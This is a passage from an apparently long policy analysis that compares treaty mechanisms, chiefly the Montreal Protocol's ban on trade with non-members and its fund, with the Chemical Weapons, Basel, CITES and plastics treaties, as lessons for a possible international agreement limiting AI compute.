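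Economic growth could have caused the change, so the researchers controlled for national income and the price of oil, a raw material for CFCs. They then modelled production as a game between the United States and the rest of the world, in which each side chose its output partly based on how much it expected the other to produce. They estimated how strongly each side responded to the other in three periods: before the 1974 warning, from 1975 to 1982, and during the negotiations.

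They concluded that the two sides' different strategic behaviour had led to a net increase in world production. The evidence is limited because the last period contains only five years of data and "the rest of the world" consisted mainly of producers in the European Community and Japan. These producers had negotiated along similar lines, but treating them as one player could still hide differences between them.

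If the researchers are right, some countries raised their CFC output to get a better limit. 1986 production and consumption figures would then overstate how much those countries depended on CFCs.

Limits on compute and payments for giving up data centres would therefore both need a baseline from before the talks began. The ozone negotiators chose 1986, a year after governments agreed in Vienna to work towards binding rules. But countries would find an earlier baseline harder to accept for AI than for CFCs. They are adding computing power so quickly that a limit based on their stock even two years earlier could force them to shut down many of their newest data centres.

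## Country histories: who held out, who joined and why

Ratification dates show when a government joined, but not what its officials were considering. Diplomatic cables, interviews and negotiators' recollections help explain their reasoning, but the people who gave these accounts had their own interests, and some of the accounts contradict one another.

### How the negotiators arrived at a ban

The United States pushed hard for trade restrictions. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated Article 4, describes the talks in an oral history for ADST, which records diplomats' recollections. At Montreal in September 1987 he argued for restrictions in three stages: on the chemicals, on products containing them, and on products made with them but not containing them, such as semiconductors. When delegates could not agree, the chairman asked the Americans and the Finns, who spoke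 for the Nordic countries, to settle their differences over lunch. British, French, German and European Commission officials came too. The group agreed to ban trade in the chemicals, list the products containing them later, and study whether a ban on the third category was feasible.

Reinstein says the whole point of the trade ban was to warn countries like South Korea that they would not gain commercially by staying out. In his example, a small refrigerator made without CFCs needed thicker walls, because the substitutes at the time cost more and worked slightly less well. A Korean manufacturer that could still use CFCs might have taken over the American market.

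That example is about protecting members' firms, although closing the market would also give Korea a reason to join. American officials had both aims before they went to Montreal. *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government records, covers the arguments in Washington. Other papers from the Archive show that the delegation had instructions to support trade rules that would protect members from a competitive disadvantage and give outsiders an incentive to join. One Archive document recommends penalising countries that stay out "by restricting their future access to our markets". Another gives more weight to business, calling for the trade provision that would best protect American industry in world markets.

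Years later, negotiators disagreed about whether the ban was mainly meant to get as many countries as possible to join, or to stop industry moving abroad, with wide membership as a side effect. If the aim was to stop industry moving, the ban could have succeeded without persuading any country to join. The OECD found very few documented cases of producers relocating to escape the controls. It attributes this partly to the fund, since producers had fewer places to relocate as membership grew.

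Much of the resistance at Montreal was to the limits on CFCs themselves. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the European Community was the main opponent of action. Company executives often served on its members' delegations, and the Americans once found an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical firm. The US government was also divided. According to the National Security Archive, the Interior Department, the budget office and the US Trade Representative all tried to weaken the treaty, and Secretary of State George Shultz helped to stop them. Reinstein, who negotiated the treaty's trade penalty, worked for the Trade Representative.

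In testimony to senators, Benedick credits the treaty's success mainly to science and to the signal it gave industry that research into substitutes would pay. He does not mention the trade ban, but his subject was how science should inform policy, so the omission is only weak evidence that he thought the ban unimportant.

A month after the conference, the US government asked all its embassies to urge other countries to join. The cable, *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (U.S. Department of State, 1987), warns of "pollution havens" in countries outside the treaty. Embassies in newly industrialising countries were to report and discourage any plans for CFC factories, partly because the market was shrinking. Tunisia, for example, planned a plant to supply its region. American officials also hoped that, with early ratifications, they would rarely have to use the trade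 restrictions.

Eight of the 24 countries that signed at Montreal were developing countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Mexico. They signed almost three years before anyone promised them a fund. But countries were not bound until they ratified, and the OECD notes that, apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the London meeting in 1990.

### China

China took almost four years to ratify the protocol, although American diplomats had expected it to join quickly. A State Department cable reports that Qu Geping, the head of China's environmental protection bureau, had given every indication that his government was pleased with the protocol and would sign and ratify it.

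Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* uses interviews with Chinese officials and experts to explain the delay. Chinese scientists had already persuaded some leaders that ozone loss was real. Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began studying it in 1984, and in 1986 the head of the state science commission sent observers to a United Nations working group in Rome.

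The ministries disagreed about what to do next. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would put Chinese CFC producers, most of which had opened recently, out of business. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and skills to replace CFCs and worried about slower growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the makers of household refrigerators, wanted to join because members would otherwise refuse Chinese refrigerators containing CFCs.

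In 1987 China's cabinet, the State Council, asked the environment agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of joining. According to Zhao and Ortolano, the ministries were preoccupied with trade because of Article 4. They eventually agreed that China would not sign until the protocol guaranteed financial and technical help for developing countries. China proposed an international fund at the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, and joined the Vienna Convention that September, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The convention required no cuts, so China could show its support while still bargaining over the protocol.

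China was in a strong position because it already consumed and produced more of the chemicals than any other developing country, and could have used far more as its economy grew. In London in June 1990 the parties agreed to create the fund, and China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991. Zhao and Ortolano call the fund a driving force behind that decision. They also mention China's wish to look cooperative and to keep a leading voice among developing countries.

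The ban was a serious threat to China as well. In 1991 imports supplied 40% of the CFCs and 10% of the halons it used. Members had to stop selling these chemicals to non-members in January 1993, so China would have had to build factories quickly or face shortages. Yet China had known about Article 4 since 1987 and still stayed out of the protocol until it had a promise of funding.

Its refrigerator exports complicate the argument that the ban was mainly responsible. They fell 58% between 1988 and 1991, before members had to ban refrigerators from outside the treaty. Joining would not by itself have won back foreign buyers who no longer wanted refrigerators with CFCs. The fund could help more, because it paid factories to change their technology.

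Once China had joined, its officials worried that donors would lose interest. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short for eligible projects, and some experts suspected that rich countries had slowed their payments because developing countries had already ratified. This worry was one reason Chinese officials wanted to phase out the chemicals well before the deadlines. In 1996 the government said it would meet the treaty's requirements provided it received "sufficient funds" and the technology it needed.

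China's response to later amendments shows that the trade ban and the fund together were not always enough to secure ratification. As of 2003, China had not ratified the 1992 Copenhagen Amendment or any that followed it (Zhao and Ortolano 2003). The main obstacle was methyl bromide, a pesticide. Farmers in rich countries had alternatives for nearly every use, but the Chinese government wanted to test them in local soils and climates first. The agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly opposed ratification. China needed money for the tests before it would ratify, but most of that money was available only after ratification.

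### India

Early in the negotiations, an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone loss was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". India's low use of the controlled chemicals helps explain the remark. The country had about 800 million people in 1986 and used roughly three grams per person, weighted by the harm the chemicals do to ozone. Americans used about 1.5 kilograms each, or 500 times as much.

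India took no part in the earlier rounds of talks and sent what the State Department called a silent observer to Montreal. Before a visit by John Negroponte, the official responsible for environmental diplomacy, the American embassy in New Delhi was to find out what the Indian government and industry intended.

The treaty's limits would not have affected India for years. Its consumption could have grown a hundredfold before it reached the 0.3 kilograms per person at which a developing country loses its grace period. But it would eventually have had to pay for substitutes that foreign companies owned, just as more of its people could afford refrigerators. India and China argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay most of the cost of repairing it, since poorer countries had more urgent problems, such as poverty and disease. Both governments made clear that they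 would join only if they received enough help.

India's public reasons were therefore about money, technology and fairness. It also had a commercial reason to care about the ban, because it planned to export CFCs and members had to refuse them from January 1990. India joined in 1992, a year after China, although the London meeting had promised both countries the same kind of help. By then China's membership had closed another large market to non-members, and members were due to stop selling CFCs to non-members within months. The fund had made joining acceptable to India, and the ban may have led it to join sooner.

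The OECD suggests that the fund was critical in getting China and India to join, and that once they had, the trade ban made membership worthwhile for practically every other country. This fits the game theory, in which paying a reluctant country to join can take a treaty past its tipping point.

### South Korea

South Korea should provide the clearest evidence that the ban worked, since American negotiators had it in mind when they wrote the ban. Reinstein remembers that the negotiators tried to get the Koreans to come to Montreal, but that Korea didn't attend. The State Department's cable lists Korea among the countries that took part without signing. The cable is probably right, because it was written a month after the conference.

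The ban posed little threat to Korea's supply of CFCs. Korean producers met 36% of the country's demand in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and the OECD thinks Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. The fund was not very attractive either, because early estimates put the cost of giving up CFCs well above the money Korea could expect from it. Korea also could not be sure of remaining eligible for the fund, since it used about 0.28 kilograms per person in 1986, close to the limit for Article 5 status.

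Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. It had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. Manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards and chips, so a ban on goods made with CFCs could have closed those markets to Korea.

The parties did not set aside the idea of banning non-members' electronics until 1993, so Korea still faced that possibility when it joined. If Korea joined to protect its electronics exports, the trade ban worked partly because nobody had yet established that this part of it was impractical. Korean refrigerators and car air conditioners were easier to identify, and members were required to refuse such products from non-members.

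Korea also had reasons to join that did not depend on the ban. As a member it could get technical help and a ten-year delay in complying with the controls, and large multinational companies were making clear that they would stop using CFCs. Benedick describes American and Japanese importers, including AT&T, Ford, Honda and Toshiba, helping electronics suppliers in Thailand to switch. Korean exporters could have expected similar pressure from their customers even if their government had stayed out.

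### Taiwan

Taiwan was also a large exporter of electronics, but most governments did not recognise it as a state, so it could not join the protocol. Letters between British officials in early 1993 show that this was awkward for members that traded with Taiwan.

Before and during the parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, several governments looked for a way to apply the rules to Taiwan without recognising it. According to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), Britain discussed two options there, a formal decision of the parties or an informal understanding about what Article 4 meant. Taiwan then raised the matter in a public statement, which in the British account ended any hope that China would agree in the foreseeable future. The other parties could in theory have outvoted China, but British officials doubted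 that those parties would risk its withdrawal from the treaty.

Article 4 restricts trade with "any State not party". The Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993) explains that this could be read as exempting Taiwan because it was not a state, or as covering it because it was outside the treaty. The department preferred the first reading because it would protect British business. British companies owned CFC plants in Taiwan, and Hong Kong, then under British rule, traded CFCs with the island. The US State Department also favoured this reading, but the European Commission considered Taiwan a non-party under the European Community's own regulation.

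Jill Barrett, a Foreign Office lawyer, advised in *Montreal Protocol* (1993) that the British reading was legitimate, though rather literal and not fully consistent with the treaty's environmental aims. But she warned that the alternative could create an "unliftable ban". Taiwan might meet every limit and still be unable to trade, because the parties could not agree on how to exempt it.

Hogwood, the official handling the matter, acknowledged that the British reading also had a drawback, because members that exempted Taiwan would lose their leverage over it. The Department of Trade and Industry suggested that they could still restrict trade on their own authority if Taiwan did not limit its CFCs. But once Taiwan joined the GATT, it could challenge those restrictions as discriminatory. The question was still open in June 1993, when Hogwood asked for legal advice on a draft European regulation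 that used both "non-parties" and "any State not Party".

Taiwan phased out CFCs before 2010, although it had no vote under the treaty and received no money from the treaty's fund. *Policy and Entrepreneurial Responses to the Montreal Protocol*, a study of six Asian economies including Taiwan and Korea, found that those with quotas had cut their CFC use very effectively. The threat to exports may have encouraged Taiwan to act, but Taiwan also faced the same pressure from foreign customers as Korea did.

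Taiwan's case also raises doubt about whether members would carry out a threat, because British officials looked for a reading of the treaty that let the trade continue when the ban would have hurt British firms. The ban applied to outsiders based on membership, but it came close to excluding Taiwan by name, since Taiwan could not end it without other governments' consent. A compute agreement open only to states would need a solution to this problem from the start, because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

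### Colombia and the late ratifiers

Colombia took part in the Montreal conference but did not sign the treaty there. It was still not a member five years later, when members were about to stop exporting CFCs to non-members. On 25 November 1992 (InforMEA, *Decision IV/17B*, 1992), the parties agreed to exempt Colombia under paragraph 8, which allows trade with non-members that comply. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* records that Colombia had submitted data showing full compliance. The exemption ran from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began, until the treaty took effect for Colombia.

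Colombia was already close to joining. Its congress approved the protocol and the London Amendment in *Ley 29 de 1992* on 28 December 1992, four days before the export ban began. Its constitutional court upheld the law the following September. The January deadline may have hurried the vote, but Colombia's main problem seems to have been a slow approval process. The exemption kept its trade going in the meantime.

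The terms of the exemption gave Colombia another reason to finish ratifying. To qualify for it as a non-member, Colombia had to comply with Article 2, which sets the limits for rich countries. The ten-year delay in Article 5 is only for parties, so a developing country that joined took on lighter duties than one that complied from outside. But Reinstein recalls that Colombia was restricting its use "to some degree", which suggests the parties may not have applied the standard very strictly.

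The parties offered other non-members a temporary version of the same arrangement. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17C*, a state that reported full compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993 could keep buying the chemicals until the parties' next meeting. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how a committee checked the data to decide which non-members deserved an exemption.

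The restrictions on HCFCs led to the later exemptions for members that had not ratified the Beijing Amendment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists these exemptions, including those granted in 2012 to seven developing countries whose limits on HCFCs were due to begin the following January. These cases provide little evidence of how much pressure the ban could apply, because the parties lifted it for countries that were only late to ratify.

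Kazakhstan is not on the list, although it did not ratify the Beijing Amendment until 2014. Members should therefore have refused to sell it HCFCs. If they refused, the ban took about ten years to bring Kazakhstan in, but if they sold to it anyway, the case is evidence of weak enforcement.

### Smuggling between members

By the mid-1990s nearly every country that made or used large amounts of CFCs had joined, but a black market had developed among them. The OECD reports an estimate that 20,000 tonnes were traded illegally each year, about a tenth of what developing countries were still using. It also quotes an article in *The Economist* saying that, for a time, only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami than CFCs.

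Rich countries had stopped making CFCs for most purposes, but their residents still owned millions of air conditioners and refrigerators that needed them. Smuggled CFCs cost less than the alternatives. The treaty did not limit recycled CFCs, so smugglers could label new ones as recycled. Smugglers also declared shipments as passing through a country and then sold them there.

Russia was a particular worry. It was breaking its own limits on ozone-depleting substances and, according to *Russia's Non-Compliance Tests the Ozone Regime* (1996), was their main supplier to at least 20 former communist countries. In July 1996 it began to restrict exports to Article 5 parties and its partners in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. In 1997 the parties agreed that every member should license imports and exports of the chemicals, so that customs officers could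 compare records.

Article 4 was little use against smuggling, because both buyers and sellers were in member countries. Funding gave the parties more influence over one another. Victor found that by the end of 1995 they had threatened to withdraw the Multilateral Fund's support only once, when Mauritania failed to report its data, and that the threat worked almost immediately. The Global Environment Facility made its support for projects in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine conditional on the compliance committee approving each country's plan.

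### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

The first evidence of the illegal CFC-11 production exposed in 2018 came from air measurements. CFC-11 breaks down slowly, so once production stops, its atmospheric concentration should fall at a fairly predictable rate, allowing for leaks from old foam and refrigerators. If it falls more slowly than expected, someone is probably releasing more.

In May 2018, scientists from NOAA and European universities reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half since 2013. They estimated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The measurements pointed to East Asia as the source. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) gives a detailed account of the case.

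Scientists can narrow down the source by using stations downwind of industrial areas. Readings rise when the wind blows from a place emitting the gas, and weather records help show where the air came from. A second paper in *Nature*, in 2019, attributed a large part of the increase to eastern China. Yang puts China's share at more than half, or over 6,500 tonnes a year if the central estimate is right. Scientists could not account for all the rest, partly because few stations covered Africa, South America and other parts of Asia.

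The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, had meanwhile bought and tested chemical samples from Chinese sellers it found online. It found CFC-11 in the ready-mixed ingredients for rigid insulating foam, and estimated that China had emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of it a year from 2012 to 2017. The group said China had tightened fire and energy standards for buildings just as it began phasing out HCFC-141b, the chemical that foam makers were using legally. This raised HCFC prices, it said, and some firms secretly went back to CFC-11. If the group is right, the HCFC phase-out that the treaty required made it more profitable to violate the treaty's ban on CFC-11.

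The campaigners handed out their report at a meeting of the parties' working group in July 2018. China's delegation praised the first *Nature* paper but denounced the campaigners' claims as baseless and their methods as illegal. It said inspectors had found no evidence of CFC-11 at nine of the 19 firms named to them and had not finished checking the other ten. Samoa's delegate said that small island states' efforts would be wasted if the large producers did not comply. Japan warned that it might struggle to maintain its level of support for the fund if production continued in countries that received money from it.

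Between August and October, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in the products of ten, and two illegal production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. That was less than 0.3% of what the campaigners thought China was emitting in a year. Even so, when the parties met in November, China called its monitoring system "extremely weak". It ran a second inspection campaign in 2019, gave inspectors portable detectors, rewarded informants and began monitoring carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFCs. In 2024 it raised the penalties.

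Emissions fell sharply, and the ozone layer's recovery was not substantially delayed. Yang thinks China's quick response helped it avoid a formal finding of blame or a penalty. The parties asked their scientists to identify gaps in the monitoring network, and in 2024 they approved $400,000 to study possible sites for new stations. One delegate was alarmed that people outside the treaty's institutions had caught the violation.

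Inspectors had watched the roughly 50 companies that legally made ozone-depleting chemicals much more closely than the many small foam makers. Scientists could still detect the cheating because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere. A secret data centre would use a lot of electricity and give off heat, but monitoring stations on other continents could not detect it.

### What case histories can prove about causes

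Participants' accounts are useful evidence of what governments discussed, but less reliable on what changed the outcome. Reinstein credits the clause he negotiated with sending the right signal, and he wrongly says, as Scott Barrett does, that the parties never had to impose restrictions. The environmental officials in Beijing whom Zhao interviewed in 1997 had some reason to emphasise the fund's importance, because their agency had gained responsibilities by managing its projects. The refrigerator ministry's argument for joining is better evidence that trade mattered, because it was made in a dispute between ministries and concerned a specific loss.

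China's case is also good evidence that the ban alone was not enough, in its first three years, to win over a large, self-confident developing country. It doesn't show whether the fund would have been enough without the ban. Korea comes closest to the opposite case, because it joined for the sake of its exports and had little to gain from the fund. But its customers were also abandoning CFCs, so we can't tell whether the ban alone would have led it to join in 1992.

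China and India's reasons for staying out are the hardest to judge. Joining without aid may have left them worse off than staying out, even with the trade ban. Or they may have expected to join eventually and held out because rich countries would pay more to get them in sooner. Their public statements would have been much the same in either case. If they were bargaining, the ban might have brought them in without any payment after 1993, when members stopped selling CFCs to non-members and refused their refrigerators. Paying them through the fund would then have brought them in only a few years earlier. But if joining without aid would have left them worse off, then without the fund, two countries with almost 40% of the world's people would have gone on building CFC factories outside the treaty.

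## Trade bans on non-members in other treaties

The ozone treaty had a fund as well as a trade ban, so its history can't show how a ban works on its own. Other treaties also restrict trade with non-members, some in circumstances closer to AI's. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with national security. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has operated for more than thirty years without the United States. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, lets non-members trade if they have the right documents. Governments negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution have considered similar rules since 2023.

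### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, forbids members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for example, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and applies stricter rules to the more dangerous ones.

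Schedule 1 covers chemicals that work as weapons or convert easily into them and have hardly any peaceful uses. Each member may make no more than one tonne of them a year and hold no more than one tonne at a time, according to *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. Members may transfer these chemicals only to other members, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. They must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer. The ban on transfers to non-members began when the treaty took effect.

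Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention includes thiodiglycol and other weapons ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Members had three years to prepare before they had to stop trading these chemicals with non-members in April 2000. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics and pesticides. Members may still sell these to a non-member if its government certifies that the buyer will use them peacefully and not pass them on. Members were due to consider stricter rules for Schedule 3 after five years, but they have not adopted a ban.

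The strictest rules therefore apply to the chemicals with the least commercial value. A non-member loses almost no business from the Schedule 1 ban, and it can still buy the bulk chemicals on Schedule 3. Most of the commercial pressure to join comes from Schedule 2. The ozone treaty exempts non-members that comply with its rules, but the convention has no such exemption for Schedule 2 chemicals.

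The clearest sign that the ban influenced a government comes from the United States, which signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but had not ratified it by early 1997. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an industry lobby group, warned senators that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, five days before it took effect. But the threat to exports had little to outweigh, because Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its chemical weapons.

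The ban has done less to persuade governments that see a military reason to stay out. The convention's 193 members have 98% of the world's people, according to *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from DOSH, Malaysia's workplace safety agency. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Egypt links its decision to Israel's nuclear weapons, and access to chemical imports would not offset those weapons.

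Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes and Russia helped arrange a deal. Members had by then been banned from supplying Syria with Schedule 2 chemicals for 13 years, so the threat of force explains its decision much better than the trade ban does. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons after Syria joined.

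Many members also lack the laws to monitor their own trade. By July 2025, the OPCW (2025) had recorded 136 members with full legislation on reporting transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, and nine with partial legislation. The remaining quarter had none on record. The figures for the other schedules were similar. A government that doesn't require its firms to report exports may not know whether those firms are obeying the ban. Chips would be easier to track at the factory, but harder once dealers in dozens of countries began reselling them.

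### Hazardous waste and a large outsider

The Basel Convention took effect in 1992, after several scandals in which firms from rich countries dumped toxic waste in poor ones. Article 4 forbids members to trade hazardous and certain other wastes with non-members. De Anzizu (2023) points out in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that without this rule, a company could avoid the convention by sending its waste to a non-member. She wrote the brief for the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group that wants a similar rule for plastics.

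Article 11 of the Basel Convention contains a large exception to the ban on trading waste with non-members. A member may trade waste with a non-member under a separate agreement that protects the environment at least as well as the convention does. The two governments decide for themselves whether their agreement meets this standard. They must notify the convention's secretariat of the agreement, but neither the secretariat nor the other members have to approve it.

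The United States has relied on this exception. It signed the convention in 1990 and the Senate gave its consent in 1992, but Congress never passed the laws needed to carry it out. American companies can still trade hazardous waste with Canada and Mexico under bilateral agreements signed in 1986. They can also send waste for recycling to other members of the OECD, which has its own control system. Costa Rica, Malaysia and the Philippines have agreements that let them send waste to the United States but not receive American waste.

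The ban does the United States little harm because the country can treat or bury nearly all its hazardous waste at home and has separate agreements with its most important foreign partners. In that respect it resembles the self-sufficient country in the game theory section. The convention also has no fund large enough to make up for the weak incentive to join, and American opponents of joining have objected to the new regulation that membership would require.

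The exception also suits the members that trade with the United States. Suppose Mexico had to refuse American waste until the United States ratified the convention. Mexican smelters would lose used car batteries that they recycle for lead, and Mexico alone could not expect to change a vote in Congress. Canada would face the same choice. Each country would lose trade by applying the pressure, while every member would share any benefit from American membership. A small country outside the convention can't offer its neighbours enough trade to make a separate agreement as attractive.

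A member of the Basel Convention can set stricter rules than the convention requires. In July 2025 Malaysia stopped importing plastic waste from countries that had not joined it, which mainly affected the United States. American exporters lost a buyer, but they could look for others or dispose of the plastic at home.

De Anzizu considers the lack of central control a weakness because members and non-members can use separate agreements to evade the convention's purpose. The case for the exception is that a strict ban might have stopped legitimate recycling or discouraged Canada and Mexico from joining. Nobody can tell whether the United States would have ratified the convention without Article 11. But American companies could keep their main waste trade without ratification, so they had less reason to lobby for ratification than the chemical industry had in 1997.

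Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, argued that the negotiators of the 2015 climate agreement should consider trade clauses like those in the ozone, waste and wildlife treaties to broaden American participation. Basel's experience suggests that such a clause would have needed much tighter limits on side deals. In a compute agreement, an exception like Basel's Article 11 would let a chip-making member make its own deal with a powerful outsider. That member would gain the most from such a deal, since the outsider would probably be one of its largest customers.

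### Wildlife and comparable documents

CITES, which took effect in 1975, uses permits to control international trade in wild animals and plants, with stricter rules for species that trade endangers more. Members ban nearly all commercial trade in the most threatened species. For many others, an exporter needs a permit showing that the specimen was taken legally and that the trade will not harm the species' survival.

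Article X of CITES says that members may accept documents from a non-member's authorities if these are comparable to the permits the treaty requires. A member importing orchids from a non-member can therefore ask for much the same assurance as it would from another member, and the non-member can trade without ratifying the treaty.

Smugglers exploited this by moving animals and plants through non-members to obtain papers that made illegal trade look legal. In response, according to de Anzizu, the members agreed in 1994 to accept a non-member's documents only if that country had told the secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them. Customs officers in the importing country could then check whether the office named on a permit had been reported to the secretariat.

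The documents rule gives a non-member a reason to set up much of the system that members need. Once it has officials who issue permits and scientists who advise them, joining requires little more and gives it a vote. Nearly every country has joined CITES, and Neumayer's results suggest that trade was part of the reason. But countries have had half a century to join, and many governments had their own reasons to protect wildlife, so the documents rule may have had only a modest effect.

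Permits work for wildlife trade because CITES mainly regulates the shipment itself. If a non-member exports a legally grown orchid with accurate papers, members have little further interest in what that country does. A compute agreement would limit how buyers use chips for years after delivery. A border certificate could confirm who bought the chips, but not which models the buyer later trained on them.

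### The plastics talks

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly agreed to start talks on a plastic pollution treaty that would cover everything from production to disposal. Before the second round of talks, in Paris in 2023, the European Union, Norway, Ecuador, Georgia, Monaco, the Cook Islands and a coalition of countries seeking a strong treaty all proposed rules on trade with non-members. To prevent free riding and leakage, De Anzizu suggested that negotiators also consider banning all imports of the treaty's covered plastics, ingredients and waste from non-members.

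The first full draft, issued by UNEP (the UN Environment Programme) in September 2023, was less strict. It would have barred members from exporting listed chemicals and products unless the treaty still allowed their use and the importing state consented. A non-member could have imported them on the same terms as a member, by giving its consent and promising to use and dispose of them safely.

Even these controls met resistance. By July 2024, every part of the trade section included an option to have no text, according to *Trade Issues and the International Legally Binding Instrument on Plastic Pollution* (Harrington, 2024), an analysis for the Quaker United Nations Office. Another option would have required all trade measures to follow World Trade Organization rules, in effect putting those rules above the treaty's.

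The legal objection is probably weaker than that option implies. Harrington finds no basis in past cases or WTO law for a WTO tribunal to rule on an environmental treaty's trade provisions. De Anzizu, who is more cautious, thinks governments may restrict trade with non-members if they apply matching restrictions among themselves, but warns that stricter restrictions on non-members could count as discrimination.

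At the Geneva round in August 2025, negotiators were still considering bans on making, importing and exporting listed products such as plastic straws, cutlery and carrier bags. UNEP's *Assembled text* (2025) shows these proposals in square brackets, which mark wording that governments had not agreed on. A few days later, delegates disagreed about a clause calling for a fair and open trading system, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 August 2025* (2025).

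The last text from the Geneva talks on plastic pollution, issued on 15 August as *Chair’s Revised Text Proposal* (Vayas Valdivieso, 2025), had no article on trade with non-members. It kept, in brackets, a principle that measures against plastic pollution should not be disguised restrictions on trade, and a proposal for a new fund. Governments still had to choose whether the treaty would take effect after 50, 60 or 97 ratifications. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's entry-into-force clause, none of these options required a minimum share of the market, so the treaty could have taken effect without any of the main producers.

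The drafts don't name the governments that wanted to leave trade out. The Irish Times' *Talks on world’s first legally binding treaty to end plastic pollution stall* (2025) names Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran as opponents of limits on production, and reports that the United States and the chemical industry supported them. These countries may not all have objected to every trade rule. But if members don't limit production, they have much less reason to ban plastic from countries that don't limit it either.

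The talks were still deadlocked in early December 2026. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production, while the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The new chairman, Julio Cordano, has offered wording that would exclude production from the treaty, and an option letting countries take any measures they think necessary for national security. His text also includes a new fund, but it is still in brackets, according to Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*. Formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that Cordano thinks a deal is possible there.

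The countries that a plastics trade ban would hurt most are helping to write the treaty, and Cordano is looking for a text that everyone can accept. The ozone negotiators had an easier task, because India hardly took part and the biggest consumers wanted a ban once they had accepted limits on themselves. If compute talks began with every major AI power and worked by consensus, any of them could block a penalty for staying out. A smaller group could adopt the penalty before inviting others to join, but it would need to control enough of the chip market for its refusal to trade with non-members to matter.

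### Comparing the treaties

| Treaty | Good traded | Share held by members | Exception for compliant outsiders | Largest holdout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting chemicals | At least two thirds of consumption at the start, now all | Yes, if the parties agree | China until 1991, then India until 1992 | All countries joined, with a fund as well as a ban |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals with military and civilian uses | 98% of world population | None for Schedules 1 and 2 | Egypt | Nearly all joined, but several states with military concerns did not |
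| Basel Convention | Hazardous and other waste | Nearly all countries, but not the largest economy | Yes, through separate agreements | United States | The largest holdout still trades with members |
| CITES | Wild animals and plants | Nearly all countries | Yes, with comparable documents | North Korea | Nearly all joined, without a general ban on trade with outsiders |
| Plastics treaty (in negotiation) | Plastic products, chemicals and waste | No members yet | No rule on non-members in the Geneva text | Not yet known | No treaty |

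Nearly every country belongs to each of the four treaties in force, although the treaties' trade rules range from a complete ban to a request for documents. The table is therefore no evidence that a stricter ban brings in more countries. Many of these governments might have joined eventually without any trade rule.

The holdouts are more informative. Some states have stayed outside for decades despite a ban, either because they had military reasons to or, in the case of the United States, because they could keep most of the trade they wanted. China or the United States might have both reasons to stay outside a compute agreement. But the table includes only one large economy that stayed out long-term, so these cases can't show whether a ban without separate deals would have brought it in.

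Negotiators can still choose who can grant exceptions. The Montreal Protocol leaves this to a meeting of all the parties, while the Basel Convention leaves it to each member and its trading partner. If a compute agreement used the Montreal rule, a member that wanted to sell chips to a powerful outsider would first have to persuade the other members that the outsider was observing the same limits.

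## Chip export controls aimed at named countries

The United States controls exports of AI chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules and grants licences. BIS began restricting AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. Its rules now also cover the memory inside the chips, the tools used to make them, and their use over the internet.

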